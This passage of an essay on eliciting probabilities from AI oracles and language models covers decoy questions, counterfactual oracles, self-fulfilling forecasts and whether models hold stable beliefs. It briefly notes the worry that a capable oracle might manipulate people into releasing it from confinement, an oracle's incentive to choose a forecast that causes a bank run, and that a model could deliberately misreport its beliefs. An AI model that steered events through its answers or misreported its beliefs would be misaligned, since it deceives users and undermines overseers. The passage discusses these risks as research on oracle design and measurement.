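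How well decoys work depends on how many other real questions Bob gets. Suppose Alice hides her question among 999 others about tickets drawn from the whole million, while the other holders keep asking about their own tickets, and Bob cannot tell who sent what. About 1,000 losers already ask him per lottery, so the decoys only double the number of questions about losing tickets. Bob is now asked about a winning ticket with a probability of about 0.5 and a losing one with a probability of about 0.002. L falls from 500 to about 250, and Bob tells Alice the probability is 1 in 4,000. The decoys would have to cover a third of all tickets to bring L down to 2, and 83% of them to bring it down to 1.1. L is exactly 1 only when Bob gets a question about every ticket.

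Decoys work much better if Bob receives Alice's thousand questions as a separate batch and knows that exactly one is real. Each ticket in the batch has a 0.001 chance of being the subject of the real question, which would count 500-fold, and a 0.999 chance of being a decoy, which would not be evidence and so has a factor of 1. L is 0.001 × 500 + 0.999 × 1, or about 1.5. Bob's answer is still about 50% too high because the real question is such strong evidence. Reducing the excess to 1% would require a batch of about 50,000 questions.

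Complete secrecy requires asking about everything. Likewise, a user of a single database has to download all of it to hide completely which entry they need. Asking about everything also wastes fewer queries than using decoys. The post puts the number of queries per useful answer at 1,000 with decoys, and the ideal at about one query per outcome. If Bob knows beforehand that he will be asked about every ticket, one query per ticket is enough, and the answers give Alice the whole distribution.

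Decoys also have to be believable. Lottery tickets are interchangeable, but someone asking whether two particular airlines will merge has no obvious list of decoys to draw from. The two airlines would stand out among 999 randomly chosen pairs of companies, most of which would have no business reason to merge.

A schedule fixed in advance achieves the same thing for recurring questions. The water utility could have its system assess all 10,000 mains every night and store the results. An engineer who sees a damp road then looks up the stored figure of 2%, so her interest can't affect the estimate. The system must be told that the nightly queries are scheduled, or it will answer 17%, as it would to a worried engineer. If the engineer asks the system directly, L is back at 10. Stored answers also go out of date, and they cover only the questions that someone anticipated.

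### Counterfactual oracles

An answer can also change the event it is about. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed the counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* to deal with this. They worried that a very capable oracle would use its answers to manipulate people, for example into letting it out of confinement.

Someone asks the oracle about a quantity, such as a company's profit next year. After it answers, the operators usually shut it down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. Occasionally, at random, they erase the answer unread. In that case, an automatic system waits for the real figure and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected reward for reporting one's true expectation. Because the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, it gains nothing by influencing readers, and its best answer is what it expects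 to happen if nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If the prediction was public, the company made 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted one. The network's error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the public ones. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. Only a published prediction of 10.5 would have come true.

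Erasing answers does not remove the evidence in the question. Suppose engineers ask about 354 mains and the water utility erases a random tenth of the answers. About 35 answers are erased, and about 6 of those mains leak. An oracle trained on these cases learns to report 17%, which is P(E|Q, answer erased), because the engineers still had a reason to ask about those mains, such as a damp road. To get the unconditional 2%, the utility would also have to choose the questions by a schedule.

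Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe a case in which this leftover evidence defeats the purpose of the design. Their oracle predicts what would happen if it did not exist. When people bring it an important question, it has strong evidence that they want an oracle's answer, so it predicts that they would build another oracle and ask that one. Its prediction then depends on the replacement's answer, which depends on the next replacement's answer, and so on until the chain reaches a self-fulfilling answer.

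Real oracles can create the same loop. If OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices, each oracle predicts prices on the assumption that nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's. Rubi and Johannes argue that the two can then settle only on self-fulfilling predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid operators to ask a second oracle a question whose answer was erased, for a similar reason. The first oracle might anticipate the second query and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

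A commenter on *Oracle paper*, a forum post announcing the work, asks why the oracle should not assume that all its future answers will be erased too. Armstrong replies that it would then base every answer on an extremely unlikely world, in which a frustrated user asks again and again and never gets a reply. With an erasure rate of 1%, even three erasures in a row have only a one-in-a-million chance. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning, so users don't lose any real answers.

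### Answers that make themselves true

Suppose a newspaper can print an oracle's forecast of the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it prints nothing, the probability is 5%. If it prints a figure below 20%, depositors relax and the probability falls to 3%. If it prints 20% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the probability rises to 99%. Two forecasts, 3% and 99%, are therefore self-confirming, meaning they are still correct after publication.

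An oracle that maximizes its score would choose 99%, because the expected squared error is 0.0099 for that forecast and 0.0291 for a forecast of 3%. The error is lower at 99% because the outcome is closer to certain. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* finds that the best-scoring forecast is usually not even self-confirming.

This 2023 paper studies forecasters who know that their forecasts affect the outcome. When people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast, a forecaster can usually gain by moving slightly away from a self-confirming forecast, because the loss from the small inaccuracy is smaller than the gain from a more predictable outcome.

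A counterfactual oracle reports the probability that a bank run would have if nobody read the forecast. In this example that is 5%, and publishing it does no harm because it reassures depositors. But if it were 25%, publishing it would start the run. The design removes the oracle's incentive to cause a run, but its forecast can still cause one. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, adds that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, one where nobody has read it, and its readers know they are not in that world.

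An oracle that looks for a self-confirming answer may find several, so something has to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate code that follows written, auditable criteria, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm. Heitzig wants to avoid the choice, because a capable system could learn to use it to steer events. In the June 2026 proposal, the oracle reports a set of probabilities determined entirely by a rule, so it has no choice to make.

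Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle reports the set C, and let f(∅) be the probability if it declines to answer. A reader who gets a set may narrow it down and act on only part of it. Heitzig therefore requires the set to consist of exactly the probabilities that can result when readers act on some part of it:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

The oracle reports the least fixed point, which is the smallest set that satisfies this equation. By the Knaster-Tarski theorem, one always exists, because enlarging a set can only add to the possible reactions to its parts.

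In the bank example, suppose depositors run if any figure in the printed set is 20% or more. The calculation starts with the chance of a run when no forecast is printed, which is 5%. Printing 5% would lower the chance to 3%, so 3% is added to the set. Printing 3%, or both figures, also gives 3%, so the calculation stops and the oracle reports {3%, 5%}.

The rule also works when no single answer is self-confirming. Suppose a bank has a 40% chance of failing without a rescue, but any published figure of 20% or more brings a rescue that cuts the chance to 2%. Publishing 40% brings the rescue, so the correct figure becomes 2%, but publishing 2% brings no rescue, so the chance stays at 40%. If publishing a set that contains 40% also brings the rescue, the oracle reports {2%, 40%}. If the answer has no effect on the event, the set contains only one number.

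But the smallest set can leave out important possibilities. In Heitzig's example, a startup's chance of success depends on the forecast, and the self-confirming values are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. With no forecast the chance is 0.4, and the smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered values up to 0.40. It leaves out the optimistic values, 0.8 and 0.9, because repeated forecasts starting from 0.4 drift down to 0.1. Heitzig also offers a variant that must include every self-confirming value, which in this example gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

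For the bank, the smallest set does not show that a run is possible. The variant gives {3%, 5%, 99%}, and printing that would start a run. Both rules take the choice away from the oracle, but whoever picks the rule still chooses between a calm month and a bank run. The oracle also has to estimate how people would react to answers it never gives. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, since only the answer the oracle gives can be compared with a real outcome.

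The set also still reflects the evidence that comes from being asked. Heitzig defines each reaction as the probability of the event given a particular answer "to this very question", and even declining to answer means that somebody asked. Suppose the bank had a 1% chance of failing before the question, and the newspaper asks mainly about banks rumored to be in trouble, so that L is about 5. The calculation then starts from 5%, which already includes the rumor, and the oracle still reports {3%, 5%}. To remove the rumor's effect, the newspaper would have to ask about every bank on a fixed schedule.

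## The view that a model holds a stable belief which its answers measure

Asking Bob for his earlier probability makes sense only if he had one, and he may not have thought about Alice's ticket until she asked. One answer is that people believe many things they have never thought about. Most people have never considered whether there is a giraffe in their kitchen, but they believe there isn't and walk in without checking. A language model could similarly have a belief about an event before anyone asks about it. Its answers would then be noisy measurements of that belief, like the slightly different readings a bathroom scale gives when someone steps on it twice.

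### Belief as a pattern in behavior

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most philosophers of mind think believing something involves having a representation of it in one's head. Others think behavior is what matters. In the entry's example, an alien named Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody knows what is inside his head, but it seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points.

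In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described how to predict a system's behavior by attributing beliefs to it. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its experience and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires in light of those beliefs. Dennett's view, called interpretationism, was that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in many cases is a believer in the fullest sense.

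The strategy works on chess computers, and Dennett applied it even to thermostats. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives a stricter definition. Attributing beliefs must explain the behavior much more simply than the alternatives do and predict it accurately across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. A thermostat arguably fails because describing its switch explains its behavior just as simply.

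Dennett also warned that language can make a belief look more precise than it is. In his example, a diner asks for some baked beans and the waiter replies, "How many?" The diner could name a number, but didn't originally want a particular number of beans. Similarly, a model may answer 17% when 15% or 20% would describe its belief just as well. An interpretationist therefore expects answers to vary, and looks for a belief that accounts for what they have in common.

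### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder turned this idea into a statistical test. They ran their 16 prompts on nine models, using 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them, and the unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment, and the unknown is which of two conditions produced the higher average response.

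Three of the prompts ask how likely the event is, and the model answers with a number, one of five ranges, or a phrase between "very unlikely" and "very likely". Another prompt asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve are the matched decision prompts, which come in three kinds (a stated threshold, error costs or a bet), each at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

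The researchers assume that each case has a latent belief, z, a single unobserved number between 0 and 1. The probability that the model states varies around z. For each yes-or-no decision j, the chance that the model acts depends on z as follows:

log odds of acting = α_j + β_j × (log odds of z)

The constants α_j and β_j belong to the prompt and are the same for every case. β_j is positive, so a higher belief always makes the action more likely. The formula is easier to read in ordinary odds, where the threshold is the belief at which the model acts half the time:

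odds of acting = (odds of z / odds at the threshold)^β_j

For example, if the threshold is 20% and β_j is 4, the model acts 76% of the time when z is 25% and 20% of the time when z is 15%. A larger β_j makes the cutoff sharper.

Without a restriction like this, any pattern of sixteen answers would pass the test, because a single number with enough digits can encode it. The formula allows only one smooth, rising curve for each prompt.

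Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on some of the cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the likelihood answers from the decisions. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers. Scores were much lower for weaker models.

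Two further results support the idea of a single belief. Giving each case two latent numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions, and neither did more flexible curves. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the curves on two domains and two ways of describing the threshold, then tested them on the third domain and third description. For example, an observer could predict how these models would bet on whether a player is a werewolf without having seen them bet or play the game.

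A user usually has only one answer. For the best models, one stated probability captured over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. For example, if the other answers together give a concordance of 0.90, where guessing gives 0.50, the stated probability alone gives at least 0.86.

How a prompt describes a decision can still affect what a model does. If the payoffs imply a threshold of 20% but a model bets only when its belief exceeds 40%, it has not followed the instructions. Weaker models often did this, and their thresholds tended to be higher for bets than for equivalent decisions. The strongest models showed almost no framing effects. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but may not hold them as probabilities. Such a model could rank patients consistently while using a different scale for each type of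 prompt.

### When actions reveal more than the stated number

Other researchers have found more conflict between what models say and do. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites work in which models' bets, tool use and responses to users' challenges often contradicted the confidence the models stated separately. Such conflicts are hard to interpret without knowing what the model wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection to defining belief by behavior, since someone who expects rain but likes getting wet may leave the umbrella at home.

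Smolin and Wilder deal with this by stating the payoffs in most of their decision prompts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, instead devised tests that work whatever the model's preferences. They described patients to four models (counting GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning as two) and asked for the probability of heart disease, diabetes, fever or colic. In a separate conversation, they gave the same description and asked for a diagnosis, which the model could decline to make.

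The first test checks whether the stated probability includes all the model's information relevant to its decision. If, among patients given a 30% chance of heart disease, those the model diagnosed with the disease have it more often than the rest, its diagnoses contain information that its stated probabilities omit. All 16 combinations of model and condition failed this test. Using the model's action along with its stated probability to predict the patient's condition reduced squared error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for the other models. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not fix the problem.

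The second test checks whether higher stated probabilities go with a shift towards diagnosing the condition. They clearly did in nine combinations, and six more were consistent with a weaker version of the requirement. Only Llama's fever diagnoses violated it. So the stated probabilities, though incomplete, were usually related to the diagnoses in the expected way.

A model can hold a stable belief and still fail the first test if it reports that belief noisily. Suppose a model's belief about each patient is either 20% or 40%, equally often, and these beliefs are calibrated. A quarter of the time, it states the wrong number. In a separate conversation, it recommends treatment only for patients whose probability it believes is 40%. Among the patients for whom it stated 20%, those it would treat have a 40% chance of being ill and the others have a 20% chance. The recommendation therefore adds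 information to the stated probability, even though the model has only one belief about each patient.

Noise of this kind is substantial. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same request, the stated probabilities had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Smolin and Wilder ran a related check using the belief they had inferred from all sixteen answers, which should be less noisy than a single report. For highly capable models, the decisions contained little information about the outcome beyond that belief. These results fit the explanation that noise causes the failures, but they don't prove it, because the two papers use different tasks and measures.

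Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model's answer changed when they told it that they would score the answer by squared error. This score rewards honest reporting, so the instruction should make no difference if the model has a single belief and reports it honestly. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the change was about as large as the variation between repeated answers to the ordinary prompt. For Llama, it was more than twice as large.

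A model may also act in line with its stated probabilities even when those probabilities are incoherent. If they were coherent, its probability that a patient has heart disease would equal the average of its probabilities of heart disease given each possible test result, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. All the models typically missed this average by much more than a statistical baseline did, including those that did well on the decision tests.

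Yamin and colleagues show that a model passes both decision tests exactly when some roughly rational decision-maker who held the stated beliefs could have produced the same data. They describe passing as closer to "failing to falsify" the reported belief than to proving that the model holds it. A sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

### Whether the number is a credence

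Economists often treat a credence as whatever number best represents a person's choices, without claiming that it corresponds to anything in the person's head. By that definition, Smolin and Wilder's results are strong evidence that capable models have credences. But Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models usually mean an internal state that helps cause the model's answers, as a person's confidence helps cause the person's answers. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs.

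Keeling and Street's first doubt about the usual measurements is that models sample their answers at random, so a single stated probability is partly luck. Asking many times reduces the luck, but the spread of answers depends on settings the user chooses, such as temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely text. Suppose a model can only answer yes or no, and says yes 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. It says yes about 84% of the time at 0.5 and about 60% at 2. The trained network is the same in all three cases, so at most one of these frequencies can equal a fixed credence stored in it.

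Keeling and Street suggest sampling from all possible tokens at a temperature of 1, the usual setting in training. This removes the arbitrary choice, but they point out that nobody has explained why the resulting frequencies should match the model's credence. Token probabilities have a similar problem, because they can change when someone rephrases the question.

Smolin and Wilder's results, obtained at a temperature of 1, partly answer this doubt. If stated probabilities were unrelated to anything else in the model, they would not predict its bets and screening decisions. The agreement must come from something the answers share. This could be a credence in Keeling and Street's sense, or a learned habit of writing what a consistent doctor would write. An interpretationist would see little difference between the two if the habit held up in enough situations.

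However, the range of situations is still narrow. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) discuss the question of what actions a language model can perform as a challenge to applying interpretationism to it. All thirteen decisions in Smolin and Wilder's work are answers to multiple-choice questions, and none of them leads to a patient being screened.

### Every prompt asks about the same case

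One patient in the experiment is a 70-year-old man with no history of high blood pressure or diabetes. Smolin and Wilder varied the payoffs and the form of the answer across sixteen prompts about him, but every prompt gave the same profile and mentioned chronic kidney disease. If the model treats being asked about the disease as a sign that he may have it, it can raise its probability all sixteen times, and the latent belief will include the increase.

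Suppose researchers ran the same experiment on the system that monitors water mains. An engineer asks about a main whose unconditional probability of leaking is 2%, and the system says 17%. Asked whether to dig if the probability is at least 10%, it says yes. It also accepts a bet that pays 9 to 1 if the main is leaking. These answers are consistent, and the latent belief that best explains them is 17%. The experiment would show that the system has a stable belief across prompts, but that belief would be P(E|Q), the probability of a leak given that someone asked.

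More prompts of the same kind would not help. The statistical model takes its scale from the stated probabilities, so z is by construction the average probability the AI model states when asked. Concordance would not reveal the problem either, because if asking multiplies every main's odds by ten, the mains stay in the same order.

The formula can also hide differences in the evidence each prompt provides. Suppose a model that accepts a bet gains 4 points if a patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point if not, so it should accept if its probability of disease is above 20%. The model treats the offer as evidence that the patient is healthy, because the person offering the bet may know the diagnosis. This halves its odds of disease compared with a plain request for a probability, so it will accept only if its answer to the plain request would have been above 33%. The fitted threshold will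 be 33%, which will look like a framing effect even though the model has responded to evidence.

This may be one reason weaker models had higher thresholds for bets. Risk aversion, which Smolin and Wilder mention, and plain error are other possible explanations. The strongest models' thresholds were close to the instructed ones. The simplest explanation is that they took about the same amount of evidence from every type of prompt. The prompts may not have changed their odds at all, but the data would look the same if every prompt multiplied the odds by ten.

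The answer ranges in a prompt can also carry information. For kidney disease, the model chooses from five ranges with boundaries at 5.07%, 7.49%, 13.02% and 29.72%. A model could infer from these oddly precise figures that most patients in the study probably have a fairly low risk.

Interpretationism allows a question to change a belief. Dennett's strategy is to attribute to a system the beliefs it ought to have given its experience, which includes the question. A water main system that kept its estimate of a leak at 2% after the engineer's question would be easier to measure but worse at predicting leaks.

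Interpretationism does offer a way to say that, before anyone asked, the system already believed a main had a 2% chance of leaking. If the system plans its own inspections every night and gives each main the priority that a 2% chance of a leak warrants, then attributing that credence to it predicts what it does. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone asking about a particular main.

Without such evidence, it may be impossible to settle what a model believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a tradition in which there is never a single correct way to determine what someone believes. For example, one interpreter might say that the water main system has a belief of 2% and tends to multiply the odds by ten when someone asks. Another might say that its belief was 17% all along. Both predict the same thing about every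 answer to an engineer, and they disagree only about what the system does when nobody asks.

The closest test for a language model would be to observe behavior that depends on a belief, without mentioning the belief to the model. A researcher could give a model the same patient profile, say that the clinic can afford three blood tests, and see whether the model chooses one for kidney function. The request would still give the model some evidence about the patient, because somebody thought tests were needed, but it would not single out the kidneys.

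*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) comes closer to this than the sixteen prompts do. The researchers trained models to hold beliefs about themselves, such as being worthless or worthy, in a setting where the model played an ordinary person talking to a counselor, and then gave them unrelated tasks. In four of the sets of models, those trained to believe they were worthless stated a need of their own 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less often than those trained to believe they were worthy. The other two pairs of opposite beliefs made a smaller difference of 3.9 to 7.9 points.

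This is evidence that a belief can affect what a model does when the task doesn't ask about it. Not every prediction held. Conformity did not change, and several other measures depended only on whether the belief was positive or negative. The researchers also trained the model to hold these beliefs, which are about the model itself. By contrast, a model's probability that a particular patient is ill has to come from the profile it has just read, and may not exist until the model works it out.

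### Beliefs that form during reasoning

Smolin and Wilder tested how much a belief depends on the reasoning that comes before an answer. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about a case without requiring a numerical probability. They collected five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases in each domain, then continued each piece five times with a request for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

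Answers that followed the same reasoning were closer together than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case, and the choice of reasoning typically explained about half of the variance. In a second experiment, the researchers gave all sixteen prompts after each of 20 pieces of reasoning per case. They could predict a model's responses better from others that followed the same reasoning than from those that followed different reasoning. Both were useful, so copies of a model tend to share beliefs, but those beliefs develop as each copy reasons.

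This affects how to measure a belief. Suppose a model's answers about one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, half of the variance comes from differences in reasoning, and the target is the average over all the ways the model might reason. Averaging 25 answers that share one piece of reasoning leaves a typical error of about 7 points, because the effect of that reasoning is the same in every answer and doesn't average out. If each of the 25 answers follows fresh reasoning, the typical error falls to 2 points.

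It is less clear that this average is what the model believes. No single conversation has to produce it, and one copy's answer may differ from the others for a good reason, such as taking into account an important detail in a patient's profile. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to entities tied to a conversation's memory rather than to the model as a whole.

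Fresh reasoning also doesn't remove the effect of being asked. In the kidney disease experiment, every piece of reasoning responded to the question of how likely this patient was to have the disease. Averaging over thousands of these responses would remove almost all the noise, but any evidence the model took from the question would still affect the average.

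## The view that beliefs belong to a conversation and not to a model

Averaging answers from many fresh conversations measures the model's belief only if the model has one. Some philosophers think a credence belongs to a single conversation. On this view, two conversations with the same network could have different credences, and neither would be a faulty measurement of a shared value.

Smolin and Wilder list three candidates for the holder of a belief: the trained model, an instance (the model together with the text now in its context), and, between these, the model while it plays a particular persona. Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to entities that are close to instances. If he is right, asking a new instance what an earlier one believed is like asking someone's twin what that person thought.

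Keeling and Street (2026) discuss an objection from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. He points out that several language models may help simulate one character in a single conversation, and concludes that no lasting mind corresponds to the character. This objection matters less for probabilities, because whichever model writes the next answer works from the same text, although different models might still draw different conclusions from it.

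### Why a text predictor contradicts itself

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues against attributing beliefs to the model itself, using ChatGPT as his main example.

1. A language model outputs either the likeliest continuation of a text or a random draw from its token probabilities.
2. When someone asks how likely an event is, the model therefore outputs a likely *sentence about* a probability. This is a different task from estimating the probability.
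3. An ideally rational model's token probabilities respect meaning. For example, "yes" is as likely after "Is A true?" as "no" is after "Is A not true?" Goldstein calls this semantic coherence.
4. The model is unsure which sentence about the probability comes next, so it spreads its token probability over several.
5. Its answers in separate conversations will therefore violate the axioms of probability.

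Yes-or-no questions are the simplest example of the problem. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". These token probabilities are consistent, but the model's answers can contradict each other. If the model always gives the most likely answer, it says no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B". If it instead samples its answers in separate conversations, the three answers are consistent only about 46% of the time, and 48% of pairs of conversations give opposite answers about A.

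Goldstein grants that some philosophers would accept such answers as reasonable guesses. He therefore moves on to stated probabilities and bets, where contradictions cost money. In his example, the model has three hypotheses about how likely A and B are.

| | Token probability | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
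| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The most likely answer for "A or B" is 30% because hypotheses 2 and 3 both give that answer and together outweigh hypothesis 1. If the model uses its most likely answers to price tickets that pay out $100, it will buy one on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell one on "A or B" for $30. It then loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would use the weighted averages, which add up correctly.

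Goldstein says sampling makes the model even less coherent. In this example, three separately sampled answers add up only 17% of the time. But averaging the answers from hundreds of separate conversations gives about 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which do add up. So if the token probabilities respect meaning, the contradictory answers are noise around a coherent set of numbers.

Goldstein would probably deny that these averages are beliefs, because the model does not bet according to the average in any single conversation. He argues that a belief must combine with desires to produce actions, and he rejects attempts to infer beliefs from token probabilities for that reason.

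### Whether the assumptions hold

The argument relies on semantic coherence and on uncertainty about which probability to state. Goldstein defends both partly by pointing to how models are trained. People who accept A usually accept "A or B" too, so a model that reflects this pattern predicts their text better. Text about likelihoods also varies, so a good predictor should spread its probability over several continuations, and training usually penalizes extreme predictions.

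The uncertainty assumption is harder to defend for models that reason before answering. Such a model can write down the three hypotheses and calculate the average, after which hardly any number other than 21% is a likely continuation.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on stock returns. They showed it 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as the next day's return falling in a given range, each in a separate session. They repeated this five times, and 95% of the answers were identical every time, even though the model gave four decimal places. The model evidently had little uncertainty about which number to state.

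The answers were still slightly incoherent, and making them coherent would have required changing them by up to 0.2 percentage points on average. Goldstein's mechanism can't be the main cause, because it requires a model that spreads its probability over several numbers. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer to each question and those answers don't fit together, its token probabilities must lack semantic coherence. Incoherence also varied widely among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, reaching about 20 percentage points for Mistral Small 3.2.

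Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested newer models on a harder task, again with a separate call for each question. In one item, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each source has been right before. One call asks how likely the plant is to close. Others ask how likely it is that a certain source is careful, and how likely closure is if the source is careful or careless. The correct answers are 25.8% for careful, and then 11.4% and 37.4% for closure, so the direct answer should be

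0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Across all such items, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the figures implied by its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by an average of 1.9. Goldstein accepts that human beings have beliefs despite some incoherence. So even if he replied that any gap makes a model incoherent, a gap of 2 points would be a weak reason to deny that the model has beliefs.

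In both experiments, however, the prompts supplied the records the model needed. Separate copies that do the same calculation on the same records will agree whether or not the model has a belief outside those conversations. Political forecasts require more judgment, so they are a better test of whether separate copies share a belief.

### Separate chats and a single chat

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, used questions of that kind from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. They wrote ten scenarios for each of three kinds of incoherence:

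- **Normalization:** they asked for the probability of an event and of its negation, which should add up to exactly 100%.
- **Monotonicity:** they asked the same question at six thresholds, for example whether Russia will control at least 70%, 75% and so on up to 95% of Donbass. The probability should never rise as the condition gets stricter.
- **Extensionality:** they described the same event in two ways, which should get exactly the same probability.

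The models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B, none of which is among today's strongest. In one setting, every question started a new chat. In the other, all the questions in a scenario shared a chat, so the model could see its earlier answers.

In separate chats, more than 50% of scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and kind of incoherence. In a single chat, the rate fell for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack "a persistent common representation" that would keep separate chats consistent. Their conclusion is close to the view that each conversation has its own beliefs.

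But a stable belief with a little noise could produce similar rates, because the tests count any deviation, however small. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers describe no repeated sampling or correction for noise.

Suppose a model's belief in an event is 35%, but in each new chat it says 30%, 35% or 40% with equal probability. Two descriptions of the event will then get different answers two-thirds of the time. If the model's answers about the negation vary in the same way around 65%, the normalization test will also fail two-thirds of the time. In a monotonicity test where the six true beliefs are 5 points apart and the answers vary in the same way, at least one pair of neighboring answers will be in the wrong order about 48% of the time. So this model would fail each test about half the time or more, even though its beliefs are stable and coherent.

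Some of the pairs also aren't the exact equivalents or opposites that the tests require. One question asks whether federal courts will "block" restrictions on mail-in ballots, and its supposed equivalent asks whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. Courts can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% may be coherent. Another pair asks whether Elon Musk will be removed as Tesla's chief executive before 2027 and whether he will still hold the job on January 1, 2027. If he resigned before then, both answers would be no.

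The probabilities a model gives for a claim and its opposite need not add up to 100% if being asked each question is itself evidence. People who ask whether China will blockade Taiwan may have different reasons from people who ask whether it will not. A model that takes this into account would answer the two questions using different evidence, as Bob did when three ticket holders asked him about their chances.

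Some violations are large. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not, for a total of 123%. But Yamin and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 10 points when they repeated the same request to other models. With that much noise, the sum of independent answers to two opposite questions would miss 100% by at least 23 points about one time in ten.

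Repeating the questions can separate noise from lasting inconsistency. Potash asked some questions in three wordings and measured, for each wording, the gap between the direct answer and the one implied by the other answers. The gap scatters around zero if a model is coherent but noisy, and stays on one side of zero if its judgments really conflict.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, equivalent to roughly 6 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. After Potash corrected for noise, GLM's gap was small and could have been zero, while Gemini's remained substantial. Averaging repeated answers would therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence but not Gemini's.

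A lasting inconsistency is evidence against the idea that all of a model's answers are noisy readings of one coherent belief. It also doesn't support the view that beliefs form separately in each conversation, because that view gives no reason to expect the same mismatch across conversations. The more natural explanation is that the trained model has stable tendencies that don't fit together. Similarly, a person may overestimate the danger of flying every time they are asked, while giving accurate estimates for each thing that could go wrong on a flight.

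### What agreement within a chat shows

Goldstein grants that his argument may not apply within a single conversation. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model has already said that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely. If it knows the axioms, the only acceptable answer for "A or B" is 70%. He calls whatever might hold these beliefs a context agent, in contrast to the agent of the underlying model. Which context agent appears may depend on how the model happens to answer the first question.

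In his example, a chat that starts with 30% for A can continue with 40% and 70%, and one that starts with 10% can continue with 20% and 30%. Both chats are coherent, although all three probabilities differ between them. So the low violation rates that Filbry and colleagues found within a chat don't show that the model had a belief before its first answer. It may have picked a number and then made the later ones fit.

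Goldstein compares this to a person with circular preferences who remembers earlier choices and avoids contradicting them. He leaves open whether such a person has coherent preferences or just acts on incoherent ones in an unusual way.

A researcher could test the explanation by editing the chat. Suppose a model gives a 35% chance of a blockade, and the researcher changes this to 70% before asking for the chance of no blockade. If the model answers 30%, it is basing its answer on the edited number. If it answers 65%, or responds that 70% was too high, its estimate depends on more than the visible answer. Deleting the first answer while keeping the question would show whether the model can stay consistent when it can't see that answer.

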